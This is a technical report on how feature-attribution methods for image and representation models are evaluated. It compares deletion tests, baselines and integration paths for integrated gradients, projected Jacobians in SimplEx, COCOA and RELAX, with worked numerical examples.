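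Blücher and colleagues got 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when they deleted the most influential patches first, and 23 when they deleted the least influential first. For example, when they filled the gaps with pieces of other training images, integrated gradients came first among three methods in one deletion order and last in the other. When they filled the gaps with a diffusion model, these two positions were reversed. They point out that someone who wanted to promote a particular method could pick the set-up that suited it.

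They found that the most-influential-first rankings agree with one another when the network still recognises the original class well after randomly chosen patches are removed. This makes sense, because removing patches in a well-ranked order can only do visibly more damage than removing them at random if random removal does not already ruin the prediction. The choice of what replaced the patches had by far the largest effect on this measure of recognition, but the network mattered too. The two networks had the same architecture, but the one with the more elaborate training procedure remained confident even when large parts of the image were a uniform colour.

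Blücher and colleagues then combined the two orders by taking the area between their deletion curves. This reduced the number of different method rankings from 17 for one order and 23 for the other to seven, and the remaining differences affected only neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Integrated gradients scored 0.23, better than the 0 of a random ranking. They had not beaten chance in ROAR, which also used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

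The deletion order can also determine which method scores better when the test measures a residual. In the second version of the three-feature example from the previous section, the integrated Jacobians are (3, 0), (−1, 4) and (2, −1). The projected Jacobians rank the features 1, 2, 3, and integrated gradients rank them 2, 1, 3. A good ranking should give large residuals when the highest-ranked features are deleted first and small residuals when the lowest-ranked features are deleted first.

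| Method | Residuals, highest-ranked first | Residuals, lowest-ranked first | Sum of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Jacobian | 3, 4.47, 5 | 2.24, 3.16, 5 | 2.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.12, 4.47, 5 | 2.24, 5.10, 5 | 1.26 |

Integrated gradients win in the first column and lose in the second, and the projected Jacobian wins on the combined measure. The MNIST experiment used only the first corruption order. Running the second would take little effort and would show whether the pixels that the projected Jacobian ranks lowest can be removed without harm.

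Blücher and colleagues also found that Shapley values, a type of attribution computed by removing features in many combinations, score best when the test removes features the same way the attribution method does. In the SimplEx experiment, the Jacobian-based method and integrated gradients both start from a black baseline input, and the test replaces pixels with black, so any such advantage should help both.

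### Does the winner change from image to image?

An average over many images can hide that the best-scoring method differs from image to image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) examined this for four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It used Krippendorff's α to measure how consistent the ranking of methods was across images. α is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value found was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector.

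Tomsett and colleagues also found that the two deletion orders gave opposite rankings. The edge detector was among the best methods when the least relevant pixels were deleted first, probably because large areas of uniform colour contain little information and an edge detector ranks them last. These results come from one network with 86% accuracy, and they warn against generalising from it. The results show only that such tests can be unreliable.

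When two methods are compared on many images and one wins on a share p of them, α is approximately (2p − 1)². For α to reach 0.65, projected Jacobians would have to beat integrated gradients on about 90 of the 100 MNIST test images. A 61 to 39 split would already be unlikely to arise by chance, but its α would be only about 0.05. Projected Jacobians could thus be better on average and still be an unreliable choice for any particular image.

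Tomsett and colleagues found the least agreement when they deleted the fewest pixels. With average-colour replacement and the most relevant pixels first, α rose from 0.29 after 20 deletions to 0.48 after 100. The advantage of the projected Jacobian on MNIST also appeared when few pixels were missing, which is a reason for caution. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes a deletion test in which integrated gradients caused by far the steepest initial fall in the class score, which then levelled off. It connects this pattern with adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that mislead a network. Projected Jacobians, like integrated gradients, average gradients, so some of their top-ranked pixels may be ones to which the encoder is unusually sensitive rather than ones that define the digit.

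### What changes when the test measures a residual

Strange images also affect the corpus residual, and the problem may be worse there, because the residual includes latent changes that have no effect on the output layer. If a broken stroke moves the representation in a direction not found in any intact digit, the residual can change even if the class scores do not.

Mixing the corpus images offsets part of this. Suppose five corrupted images have equal weights, and the damage moves each of them two units in mutually perpendicular directions. Their mixture then moves only 2/√5, or about 0.9 units, compared with the full two units if they all move in the same direction. The strangeness of corrupted images therefore matters most when the encoder shifts all broken digits in a similar direction. Blacking out inked pixels at random would show how large this shared shift is.

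Comparing two attribution methods doesn't remove the problem, because they can damage the image differently with the same number of pixels. One might cut through a stroke while the other thins its edges. One might also remove more ink by choosing brighter pixels. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises a similar concern for language models and corrects its scores for the amount of information each method is expected to remove. For MNIST, one could plot the residual against the total brightness removed instead of the number of pixels. Ranking pixels by brightness alone would be another useful control, since it removes ink as fast as possible without using the network.

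Blackening pixels causes less trouble on MNIST than on photographs. Most of a typical digit image is already black, so blackening a pixel at the edge of a stroke just makes the stroke thinner, although a hole in the middle of a stroke is more unusual. Information leaking through the shape of the holes is also a smaller concern, because Crabbé and colleagues did not retrain the encoder, so it could not learn what the holes mean.

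But replacing pixels with black creates two other difficulties. First, removing ink can produce a different digit instead of an incomplete one. An 8 without its left side looks like a 3, and its representation may move towards those of real 3s. If the test image is a 3, this could even improve the reconstruction. Second, the test cannot measure the importance of pixels that are already black. Samek and colleagues point out that the missing strokes on the left of a 3 are strong evidence that it is not an 8. An encoder may well rely on those empty areas, but with a black baseline input both methods give them a score of zero, and the test cannot show that this is wrong. The original pixel flipping could have, because it also turned black pixels white.

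MNIST may also be too easy a dataset to show differences between good methods. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports deletion scores with deleted pixels replaced by black. Five of the seven methods, including integrated gradients, scored between 0.120 and 0.135, where lower is better. Guessing among ten digits would give about 0.1, which leaves little room for a better score.

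Estimating deleted pixels from their neighbours would avoid leaving black holes in the digit, but it would change what the test measures. If all eight neighbours are white, the estimate is white too, and the digit hardly changes. At the straight edge of a thick stroke, where three adjacent and two diagonal neighbours are white, the estimate is 3/6 + 2/12 = 2/3 of full brightness. In a vertical line one pixel wide, it is 1/3. Deleting one to five pixels would therefore often do little damage, whichever method chose them, and rankings that remove compact patches would have an advantage. The test would measure how much information a pixel adds beyond what its neighbours provide, while the projected Jacobian measures how far the pixel moves the representation from that of a black image.

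### Retraining when the representation is the thing explained

ROAR works for classifiers because accuracy means the same thing for every network, whereas the meaning of a latent distance depends on the encoder. A retrained encoder has a new latent space, in which the old test representation h has no meaning and distances may have a different scale. Dividing each residual by the length of the new shift would help with the scale, but the result would still describe how well a new network can represent damaged digits, not which pixels the original representation depends on.

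Retraining would also take a lot of computation. The projected Jacobians depend on the test image, so each test image would need its own altered training set and networks. With 100 test images, four values of n and five repetitions, that means training 2,000 networks, compared with 20 for integrated gradients computed for each image's own class.

One could instead fine-tune a copy of the encoder, following Zheng and colleagues, and train it to keep the original representations of intact digits. This also requires choosing a target for damaged digits. If the target is the representation of the intact digit, the copy learns to compensate for the damage, and the residual measures only the information it cannot recover.

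A cleaner solution is to train the classifier with random blackouts from the start and then explain that classifier. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a similar condition in its definition of faithfulness, which requires the model to have been trained on the kind of altered input that the attribution relies on. On MNIST, this would take one small network per repetition. The test would use the same network that the scores explain, and that network would already have been trained on digits with blacked-out pixels. The result might not hold for an ordinary classifier trained only on intact images, such as one a doctor might already be using.

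### Choosing a test in 2026

Researchers still use pixel-corruption tests, but some now take more precautions. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for a recent type of image model, selects its settings on one set of images and evaluates them on 1,000 others. It fixes the average colour as the main replacement value in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the value that gives the best results afterwards. It also combines both deletion orders and repeats the test with blurred pixels.

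Such precautions cannot settle what a test should measure. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine three common criteria. The first checks whether the scores predict how the output changes when the input changes, the second whether the top features alone preserve the prediction, and the third whether removing those features destroys it. They prove that any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of criterion needs its own justification, based partly on what the explanation is for.

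Completeness cannot be used to choose between projected Jacobians and integrated gradients, because both have it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods with this property automatically pass evaluations that check for it.

SimplEx's scores are meant to explain a reconstruction, so measuring the residual is justified. But that purpose gives no reason for replacing pixels with black rather than another value, or for deleting only the highest-ranked pixels. A convincing result would have to hold under changes to both choices.

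## Do later tests on representations agree?

No one appears to have published a replication of the SimplEx corruption test. No comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used one attribution method to explain both a class score and a latent position, then tested the two explanations against each other. The closest evidence comes from four papers from 2022 to 2024 on explaining representations. They cover more encoders than the MNIST experiment and add controls it lacked. One also changes the target function while keeping the attribution method fixed.

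### Comparing a representation with itself

Crabbé and van der Schaar wanted feature scores for encoders trained without labels, which have no class score to explain. Heat maps for individual latent coordinates were hard to interpret, even in networks designed to give each coordinate its own meaning. A coordinate could respond to one image but not to a similar one, and several coordinates often responded to the same part of an image.

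Their method, label-free feature importance, combines all the coordinates into one target function:

q(x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

Here x is the fixed image being explained, and x′ can be any input. Each coordinate of the representation is weighted by its value for x, so coordinates that are zero for x drop out. Any attribution method that is linear in its target function can then score the features of x. If the method also satisfies completeness, the scores add up to ‖h‖² minus a constant, where h = g(x). For integrated gradients, the constant is h · h₀, the value of q at the baseline input.

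Under integrated gradients, the label-free score of feature i is h · jᵢ, where jᵢ is its integrated Jacobian. If SimplEx uses x as both the test example and the only corpus example, the reconstruction is exact and the projected Jacobian is (h − h₀) · jᵢ / ‖h − h₀‖², where h₀ is the baseline's representation. When h₀ is zero, the label-free score is ‖h‖² times the projected Jacobian, so the two methods rank the features identically. In the small encoder from the earlier sections, the input (2, 1) has the representation (4, 3). Its label-free scores are 20 and 5, and its projected Jacobians are 0.8 and 0.2.

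The rankings can differ if h₀ is not zero. Suppose an engineer subtracts 5 from the second latent coordinate for every input. Distances, integrated Jacobians and projected Jacobians stay the same. But h is now (4, −2), and the label-free scores become 0 and 10, which reverses the order. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that rotating the latent space does not affect their scores, but moving its origin can. The final encoder layer of their MNIST network has no activation function, so its coordinates can be negative and zero has no special meaning. Using h − h₀ instead of h would remove the problem.

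### The label-free corruption test

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their scores on three encoders, none of them trained with labels.

| Data | Encoder | Latent dimensions | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Part of a network that removes noise from images | 4 | Black |
| ECG5000, recordings of single heartbeats | Part of a network that reproduces its input | 64 | The average normal heartbeat |
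| CIFAR-10 photographs | SimCLR, trained to give altered copies of one image similar representations | 512 | A blurred copy of the image |

They replaced the highest-ranked pixels or time steps of each test example and measured the latent shift, the distance between the example's representations before and after the replacement. If the corpus contains only the test example itself, the original residual is zero and there are no weights to refit, so the latent shift equals the increase in the corpus residual. The experiment is therefore a special case of the SimplEx test.

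The curves show the average shift, with 95% confidence intervals, for several numbers of replaced features. Integrated gradients produced the largest shifts on all three encoders, ahead of methods that included plain gradients and Gradient SHAP, a related method that averages gradients at random, slightly noisy points. For every method, replacing the features it selected caused much larger shifts than replacing random features.

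That control is weak on MNIST because most randomly chosen pixels are already black. It is more informative for heartbeats and photographs, where the replacement changes almost every feature.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also ran ROAR, the test with retraining, on MNIST. They measured the new network's loss on test images, which can be compared between networks, unlike a latent distance. Removing highly ranked pixels again did more harm than removing random ones.

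These experiments make it more credible that averaged gradients can find features that matter to a representation. They do not show whether a latent target function is better than a class score, because every method in the comparison explained the same function q. In 2021, Crabbé and colleagues had instead compared two target functions using one way of averaging gradients. The label-free test also involves no mixture, so it cannot show whether the scores still work when other corpus images can compensate for the corrupted pixels.

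### Similarity to chosen examples

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, point out that an image's similarity to itself answers only one question about it. A user might instead want to know which pixels make a picture of a dog resemble pictures of cats. Their method, COCOA, therefore uses two sets of examples, a corpus and a foil. This report calls them the reference set and the contrast set, because SimplEx also has a corpus. SimplEx scores the features of its corpus examples, whereas COCOA scores the features of the image being compared with the examples.

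The target function is

γ(x′) = average similarity of x′ to the reference set − average similarity of x′ to the contrast set.

Lin and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two representations, which ignores their lengths. They also test a version with dot products, where γ measures position along the direction from the average contrast representation to the average reference representation.

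The projected Jacobian turns out to be a special case of the dot-product version. If the reference set contains only SimplEx's test example and the contrast set only the baseline input, then

γ(x′) = h · g(x′) − h₀ · g(x′) = (h − h₀) · g(x′).

Applying integrated gradients to this function on a corpus example gives its projected Jacobians, up to the constant factor ‖h − h₀‖².

The choice of contrast can change the scores considerably. In the small encoder, the input (2, 1) has integrated Jacobians of (2, 4) for feature a and (2, −1) for feature b. If the reference representation is (4, 1) and the contrast is the baseline (0, 0), a scores 12 and b scores 7. With (4, −2) as the contrast, a still scores 12 but b scores −3. Feature b moves the representation towards both the reference and this contrast, but more towards the contrast, so it now counts against the resemblance to the reference.

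### Changing only the target function

Lin and colleagues tested SimCLR on ImageNet, SimSiam (another method that trains without labels) on CIFAR-10, and a classifier for MURA, a collection of bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. They explained 250 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and 50 X-rays from MURA. Each reference set had 100 images of one class, and the contrast set had 1,500 random training images. They ran each experiment five times.

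They compared four target functions under each of three attribution methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and RISE, which scores pixels by masking parts of the image at random. They replaced deleted pixels with blurred values. One metric was the probability of the reference class, which a linear classifier predicted from the representation. The table gives the areas under the insertion and deletion curves for integrated gradients on images from the reference class. A good attribution has a large area under the insertion curve and a small one under the deletion curve.

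| Target function | ImageNet: insertion, deletion | CIFAR-10: insertion, deletion | MURA: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to itself | 0.362, 0.136 | 0.403, 0.249 | 0.631, 0.513 |
| Similarity to itself minus contrast | 0.377, 0.125 | 0.401, 0.243 | 0.690, 0.453 |
| Similarity to reference set | 0.377, 0.147 | 0.355, 0.249 | 0.653, 0.500 |
| Reference minus contrast (COCOA) | 0.422, 0.119 | 0.386, 0.230 | 0.807, 0.330 |
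| Random ranking of pixels | 0.269, 0.268 | 0.329, 0.329 | 0.624, 0.629 |

The target function made a large difference on the X-rays. With similarity to itself, the insertion score was barely better than for a random ranking, while COCOA raised it from 0.631 to 0.807. On CIFAR-10 the choice hardly mattered, except that similarity to the reference set alone did clearly worse. Its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.106, compared with 0.154 for similarity to itself, 0.158 with the contrast and 0.156 for COCOA.

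The differences are larger when the image and the reference set belong to different classes. The ImageNet values in the next table are in ten-thousandths because the classifier gave the wrong class almost no probability.

| Target function | ImageNet (× 10⁻⁴): insertion, deletion | CIFAR-10: insertion, deletion | MURA: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to itself | 3.5, 4.4 | 0.061, 0.079 | 0.394, 0.481 |
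| Similarity to itself minus contrast | 3.4, 4.4 | 0.062, 0.082 | 0.354, 0.518 |
| Similarity to reference set | 10.9, 2.3 | 0.094, 0.066 | 0.609, 0.262 |
| Reference minus contrast (COCOA) | 16.9, 1.6 | 0.099, 0.059 | 0.647, 0.213 |
| Random ranking of pixels | 4.9, 5.0 | 0.070, 0.070 | 0.406, 0.407 |

On CIFAR-10 and MURA, attributions that explained an image's similarity to itself did worse than a random ranking of its pixels. This makes sense because the pixels that make a dog look like a dog often also make it look unlike a cat, so deleting them can raise the probability of "cat".

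The class that integrated gradients explained in the SimplEx experiment is unknown. If it was each corpus image's own class, the COCOA results suggest that a mismatch with the test image's class could have made a useful attribution method do worse than chance.

Across the two settings, three encoders, three attribution methods and two curves, COCOA had the best average in 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception was insertion on CIFAR-10 under integrated gradients, where similarity to itself scored 0.403 and COCOA 0.386, with overlapping confidence intervals. When Lin and colleagues replaced cosines with dot products, COCOA scored 0.379 and similarity to itself 0.343, so the measure of similarity can also change which target function scores best.

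The dot-product version is closer to the projected Jacobian. It also gives some idea of how much the choice between h and h − h₀ matters in practice, since subtracting the contrast set moves the origin in much the same way. This subtraction changed the areas by about 0.01 or less for images of the reference class under integrated gradients. The reversal in the small encoder is possible, but these three encoders show no sign of an effect that large.

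### Removing the need for gradients

Attribution methods for representations do not have to use gradients. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2023) introduced one that does not in *RELAX*. It hides random parts of an image thousands of times and compares each masked representation h̄ with the original h. The score of pixel i is the average of

s(h, h̄) × Mᵢ,

where s is the cosine similarity and Mᵢ is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is hidden, with values in between near the edges of a mask. A pixel scores highly if the representation tends to stay similar when the pixel is visible. The encoder can be any function that turns an image into a vector, including hand-designed ones that are not neural networks.

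RELAX is more closely related to integrated gradients than it looks. Take a linear encoder for which a black image has the representation zero. Let every pixel be visible with probability p, independently of the others, and use the dot product as the similarity. The masked representation is the sum of the visible pixels' integrated Jacobians, so the score is

Rᵢ = p(1 − p) h · jᵢ + p²‖h‖².

The last term is the same for every pixel, so RELAX ranks the pixels exactly as label-free integrated gradients do. In practice the rankings differ because encoders are nonlinear, the cosine does not depend on length, and RELAX hides patches instead of single pixels. Wickstrøm and colleagues draw each mask on a 7 × 7 grid and enlarge it smoothly to 224 × 224 pixels, so neighbouring pixels get similar scores.

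They use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error of each score below 0.01 with 99% probability. But their formula gives a limit of about 0.03 for 3,000 masks, and a limit of 0.01 would require about 26,500. The errors they measured were much smaller than the formula's limit, so the discrepancy probably makes little difference to their results.

The main tests checked whether high scores fell on the objects in photographs. Across three encoders and two datasets, the top-scoring pixel lay on an object in 68% to 87% of images with RELAX and in 33% to 59% with integrated gradients. In a user study, 13 people each chose their preferred explanation for ten images. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, and a variant that removes uncertain scores received 29. The user study did not include integrated gradients.

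This was not a fair test of integrated gradients, because the two methods were applied to different target functions. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the average of all the latent coordinates, which corresponds to the direction (1, 1, …, 1) for every image, regardless of its representation. A poor result could come from the method's averaging of gradients or from this rather arbitrary direction.

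Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NEM-U*, give integrated gradients the label-free target instead. Two of them also worked on RELAX. For one measure, they take as many top-ranked pixels as the marked object regions contain and calculate the share that falls inside those regions. For the encoders that both papers tested, RELAX led integrated gradients by 18 to 23 percentage points in the 2023 paper and by 15 to 21 in the 2024 paper. The two papers used different random samples of images, so the small change may not mean much. Most of RELAX's lead on this measure evidently does not come from the choice of target function.

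Both papers also used the monotonicity score, which correlates the size of the feature scores with the uncertainty in a classifier's predictions, and the ranking of the two methods reversed between the two papers. In 2023, RELAX scored 0.183 for the encoder trained with labels, compared with 0.124 for integrated gradients of the average coordinate. In 2024, label-free integrated gradients scored 0.512 and RELAX 0.463. This reversal would be expected if the earlier target function had lowered the score of integrated gradients. But the classifier also changed, because Wickstrøm and colleagues used a separate, older network, while Møller and colleagues used the network that contained the encoder.

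Lin and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because they combine RISE with an image's similarity to itself, which is essentially RELAX. With the same cosine target and images from the reference class, this method had better insertion scores but worse deletion scores than integrated gradients on all three encoders. On CIFAR-10, for example, it scored 0.630 for insertion and 0.283 for deletion, compared with 0.403 and 0.249 for integrated gradients.

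Lin and colleagues ran a control experiment that helps explain this pattern. They computed COCOA scores from untrained networks with random weights. With RISE on CIFAR-10, these scores gave 0.455 for insertion and 0.433 for deletion, while randomly ordered pixels gave 0.329 for both. Smooth patches seem to raise both curves, perhaps because an image with a few large blurred areas is easier to recognise than one with many scattered blurred pixels. Part of RELAX's advantage on insertion therefore probably comes from the shape of its masks, which should also worsen its deletion score.

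In tests by Møller and colleagues, RELAX took about two seconds to explain an image, compared with 0.07 seconds for integrated gradients. The difference would add up in SimplEx, which requires scores for many corpus images per test image.

### Does each method win on its own metric?

When Lin and colleagues measured γ instead of a class probability, COCOA came first or tied for first in every comparison. They call this perhaps unsurprising, since γ is exactly the function that COCOA explains. They did not compare COCOA with the label-free scores on the latent shift. Crabbé and van der Schaar measured the latent shift but included no other target function.

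Class probability is a more independent metric, but it is still closely related to γ. A linear classifier learns a direction in latent space that separates one class from the others. COCOA's direction runs from the average random image to the average image of the reference class, so the two directions are probably quite similar. None of the four target functions was the class score itself, which would be expected to do best on this metric. Including it would have shown how close COCOA comes to that score's performance.

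A method can lose on a metric that resembles its training objective. Møller and colleagues trained a second network, NEM-U, to produce small masks that preserve an image's representation. They then scored each mask by dividing the cosine similarity it preserved by its size. NEM-U won four of eight comparisons, and the filtered variant of RELAX won the other four, although nobody had trained it for this purpose. The training objective was a weighted sum of similarity and size, whereas the metric was their ratio, and that difference may have been enough to remove NEM-U's advantage.

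The MNIST result for projected Jacobians falls between these cases, because the corpus residual is related to their target function but not identical to it. The later experiments make it quite plausible that the choice of target function caused the advantage, but they cannot confirm this because none compared a class score with a latent position on the same encoder.

Researchers could check this directly by applying integrated gradients to three target functions: the class score, the similarity h · g(x′) and the position along the shift from h₀ to h. They would use the same baseline, path and images for all three, and measure the residual, the latent shift and the class probability for each. If each target function scored best only on the metric closest to it, the MNIST result would reflect the choice of metric. If the position along the shift also did well on the other metrics, that would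 support using it more generally.

An independent test also needs a correct answer that does not come from any of these formulas. One could add a small grey square to half of the MNIST images and train a network to predict both the digit and whether the square is present. SimplEx would then reconstruct two test images of the same digit, one with the square and one without, from corpus images that include squares. The square's pixels should count in favour of the reconstruction for the first test image but not for the second. Removing a square leaves an ordinary digit like those in the training data, so the result would not depend on how the network handles damaged images.

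## Do the scores depend on the baseline, the path and the model?

Like integrated gradients, the integrated Jacobian requires choosing a starting input and a path from it. Neither choice affects SimplEx's mixture, because the weights and the corpus residual depend only on the latent representations of the corpus and test examples. Two users can therefore get the same mixture but different feature scores.

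### Starting from a different input

So far, the baseline for the small encoder g(a, b) = (a + 2b, a² − b) has been (0, 0). Suppose a and b are clinical measurements and the average patient is (1, 0), whose latent representation is (1, 1). With this patient as the baseline, the shift to the test representation (4, 1) is (3, 0) instead of (4, 1), and the shares in the mixture change as follows.

| Corpus example | Feature | Share with baseline (0, 0) | Share with baseline (1, 0) |
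|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), weight 0.6 | a | 42% | 20% |
| (2, 1), weight 0.6 | b | 25% | 40% |
| (0, 2), weight 0.4 | a | 0% | −13% |
| (0, 2), weight 0.4 | b | 33% | 53% |

Feature a of the first example falls from first place to third. Feature a of the second example scored zero before because its value equalled the baseline's, but now it counts against the reconstruction. Both columns add up to 100%, so completeness is no reason to prefer either.

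The baseline affects the projected Jacobian in two ways. It changes the integrated Jacobians, which for the first corpus example go from (2, 4) and (2, −1) to (1, 3) and (2, −1). It also changes the direction of projection. Projecting the new integrated Jacobians onto the old direction would give a tie, with 7/17 for each feature, and b is ahead only with the new direction. The baseline doesn't have this second effect on the integrated gradients of a fixed class score. For the class score used earlier (twice the first latent coordinate plus the second), the integrated gradients change from 8 and 3 to 5 and 3, so their order stays the same. Projected Jacobians could therefore be more sensitive to the baseline than integrated gradients, though one small example can't show how often this happens.

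With a black baseline, an image pixel's score is proportional to its brightness. A pixel at 10% brightness gets a tenth of the score of a white pixel with the same average derivative, which puts dark objects in photographs at a disadvantage. On MNIST, a white baseline would give the white strokes a score of zero, so only the background could score. The average of all training digits would be grey in the middle, so both strokes and gaps could score, including the open left side that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. But an average digit still carries information. Its representation may lie closer to some digits than to others, and the scores would measure the shift away from that blurred shape.

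Crabbé and colleagues use an average patient for prostate cancer. Their network has 26 inputs. Three are for age, comorbidities and PSA (a blood marker). There are 23 others, which is also the total number of possible categories for treatment, grade, stage and the two Gleason scores, which describe how the tumour looks under a microscope. If each category has its own yes-or-no input, as these numbers suggest, the average patient has a fractional value for every treatment, which no real patient would have.

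The baseline patient is probably also sicker than most. Crabbé and colleagues say that a shift from the baseline shows how a patient differs from the population average, but they average over a training set drawn from a balanced selection of patients, whereas 93.8% of patients in the original data survived or died of something else. They mention averaging over the corpus instead. With a British corpus, this could reverse the sign of a score, because the British patients were generally older. A 70-year-old might be older than the American average but younger than the British one.

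*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2025) uses unlearning, which makes a network lose something it has learned, to find a separate baseline for each image. SimplEx could not adopt this without a change, because its decomposition assumes that all corpus examples share one baseline. If example k had its own baseline with representation h₀ₖ, the weighted integrated Jacobians would add up to

ĥ − Σₖ wₖh₀ₖ,

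which is the shift from a mixture of baselines. SimplEx could project onto this shift instead, but the starting point would then change with the test example and might not correspond to any input. A simpler precaution is to repeat the calculation with several shared baselines and see which features stay near the top.

### Taking a different path

The straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to an example. For a path γ(t) that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and reaches the example when t = 1, the integrated Jacobian of feature i becomes

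jᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂xᵢ) γᵢ′(t) dt,

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which the feature changes and the derivative is taken at γ(t). On the straight line, this speed is constant. The scores are complete on any such path, by the same argument as before.

The path affects the scores only when features interact. No latent coordinate of the small encoder combines a and b, so every path gives the same scores. But in the earlier example, where a coordinate was the product of a and b, the straight line gave each feature half of the change. A path that raises a first and then b gives all of the change to b, because a has no effect while b is zero.

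The practical objection to the straight line is that points on it can be images unlike any the network was trained on, and erratic gradients there enter the average. Guided Integrated Gradients (2021) is meant to avoid these gradients by changing the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Manifold Integrated Gradients (2024) is meant to keep the images realistic by using a variational autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a short code and decodes it again. The method follows the shortest path through the space of codes, where length is measured by how much the decoded images change along the way.

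*Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its method encodes the baseline and the image, then moves from the baseline's code to the image's code in 200 steps. At each step, it decodes the current code and calculates how strongly the class probability depends on each number in the code. It then moves only the 5% of numbers with the weakest effect towards their final values. Each pixel's score comes from its gradients at the decoded images, multiplied by how much the pixel changes between steps.

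The tests covered three image collections with three classifiers each. The table gives the results for 500 ImageNet photographs, measured as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (straight line) | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.202 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.152 | 0.217 | 0.160 |
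| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.284 | 0.277 |
| Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.271 | 0.326 | 0.328 |

The new method did better than the straight-line path in all nine comparisons. Manifold Integrated Gradients did worse than the straight line in eight of them, so more realistic images along the path are evidently not enough to improve the results. Guided Integrated Gradients did better than the straight line in six, tied in one and did worse in two. In a larger run with 5,000 photographs and ResNet18, the new method scored 0.267, the guided path 0.253 and the straight line 0.154.

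The scores also depend on the autoencoder. Across four autoencoders, the scores for ResNet18 on ImageNet ranged from 0.233 to 0.264, and the autoencoder that reproduced images most accurately gave the lowest score. Guided Integrated Gradients, which needs no autoencoder, did better than that lowest score.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents another method from the same team, which needs no second network. It treats the difference between the image and the baseline as a table of numbers and uses singular value decomposition to split it into components. Each component is a simple pattern of rows and columns, and its singular value measures its strength. In photographs, the strong components usually contain the broad shapes and the weak ones the fine detail and noise. The path adds the strongest components first. With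 the default setting, if the strongest component has strength 10, it enters between t = 0 and t = 0.4, and a component of strength 2 enters between t = 0.48 and t = 0.88.

Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better test results than earlier path methods. They also prove that if components are added strictly one after another, each partial image is the closest possible approximation with that number of components. They stress that this justifies how they build the path but does not show that the scores are faithful to the network. The straight-line path does not guarantee faithful scores either.

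### What the new paths would have to show for reconstructions

These results all concern class scores, but much of the theory carries over to latent representations. Applying the output layer to the integrated Jacobian still gives the integrated gradient on any path fixed in advance. The spectral path is fixed in advance because it depends only on the image and the baseline.

Guided paths depend on the gradients of the function being explained, so the class score and the position along the shift from h₀ to h would generally produce different paths. Comparing their attributions would then no longer isolate the effect of the target function. The position along the shift also depends on the test example, so an experiment like the one on MNIST would need a new path for each pairing of the 500 corpus images with the 100 test images.

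The new paths can also give scores to background pixels. In a 2 × 2 image with three white pixels and a black one in the bottom right corner, the strongest component alone raises the black pixel to 0.45, and the second brings it back to zero. If a latent coordinate's derivative with respect to this pixel is 2 on the way up and 1 on the way down, the pixel contributes 0.45 × 2 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 to that coordinate, although it is black in both the baseline and the image. Paths through an autoencoder can have the same effect, since a decoded image can differ from the original at any pixel.

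This could help explain digits, where gaps matter. But the pixel-corruption test in the SimplEx paper replaces pixels with black, so some of its deletions would fall on pixels that are already black and change nothing. A new path could then do worse in the test even if its scores described the encoder better.

A fair experiment would use two target functions, the class score and the position along the shift, and compute scores for each along both the straight line and the spectral path. Using the same encoder, baseline and images, researchers could measure how much the corpus residual increases when pixels are replaced in the order given by each of the four rankings, and repeat this with several replacement values. The spectral path would be useful for SimplEx if, with the position along the shift as the target, its ranking increased the residual more than the straight line's did. The two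 class-score rankings would show whether any gain is specific to that target.

Patient records would need a different solution because, unlike images, they have no broad shapes to introduce first. A path through realistic patients would require a generative model of patients, and the model's quality would affect the explanations. A straight line doesn't need such a model, but it passes through patients with fractions of several treatments.

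### Scores for pairs of features

In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó derived integrated Jacobians for models that measure the similarity of two texts. The method scores pairs of words, one from each text, because the effect of a word in one text depends on what the other text contains.

In the notation used here, let jᵢ be the integrated Jacobian of feature i in the first input and kₘ that of feature m in the second. The score of the pair is their dot product:

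Aᵢₘ = jᵢ · kₘ.

The jᵢ add up to the first input's shift from its baseline, and the kₘ add up to the second input's shift. So the sum of all pair scores is the dot product of the two shifts.

Projected Jacobians are sums of such pair scores. Let the first input be the corpus example (2, 1) and the second be the test example (1.5, 1.25), both with the baseline (0, 0). The integrated Jacobians of the test example are (1.5, 2.25) for a and (2.5, −1.25) for b. These give the following pair scores.

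| | Test feature a | Test feature b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus feature a | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Corpus feature b | 0.75 | 6.25 | 7 |

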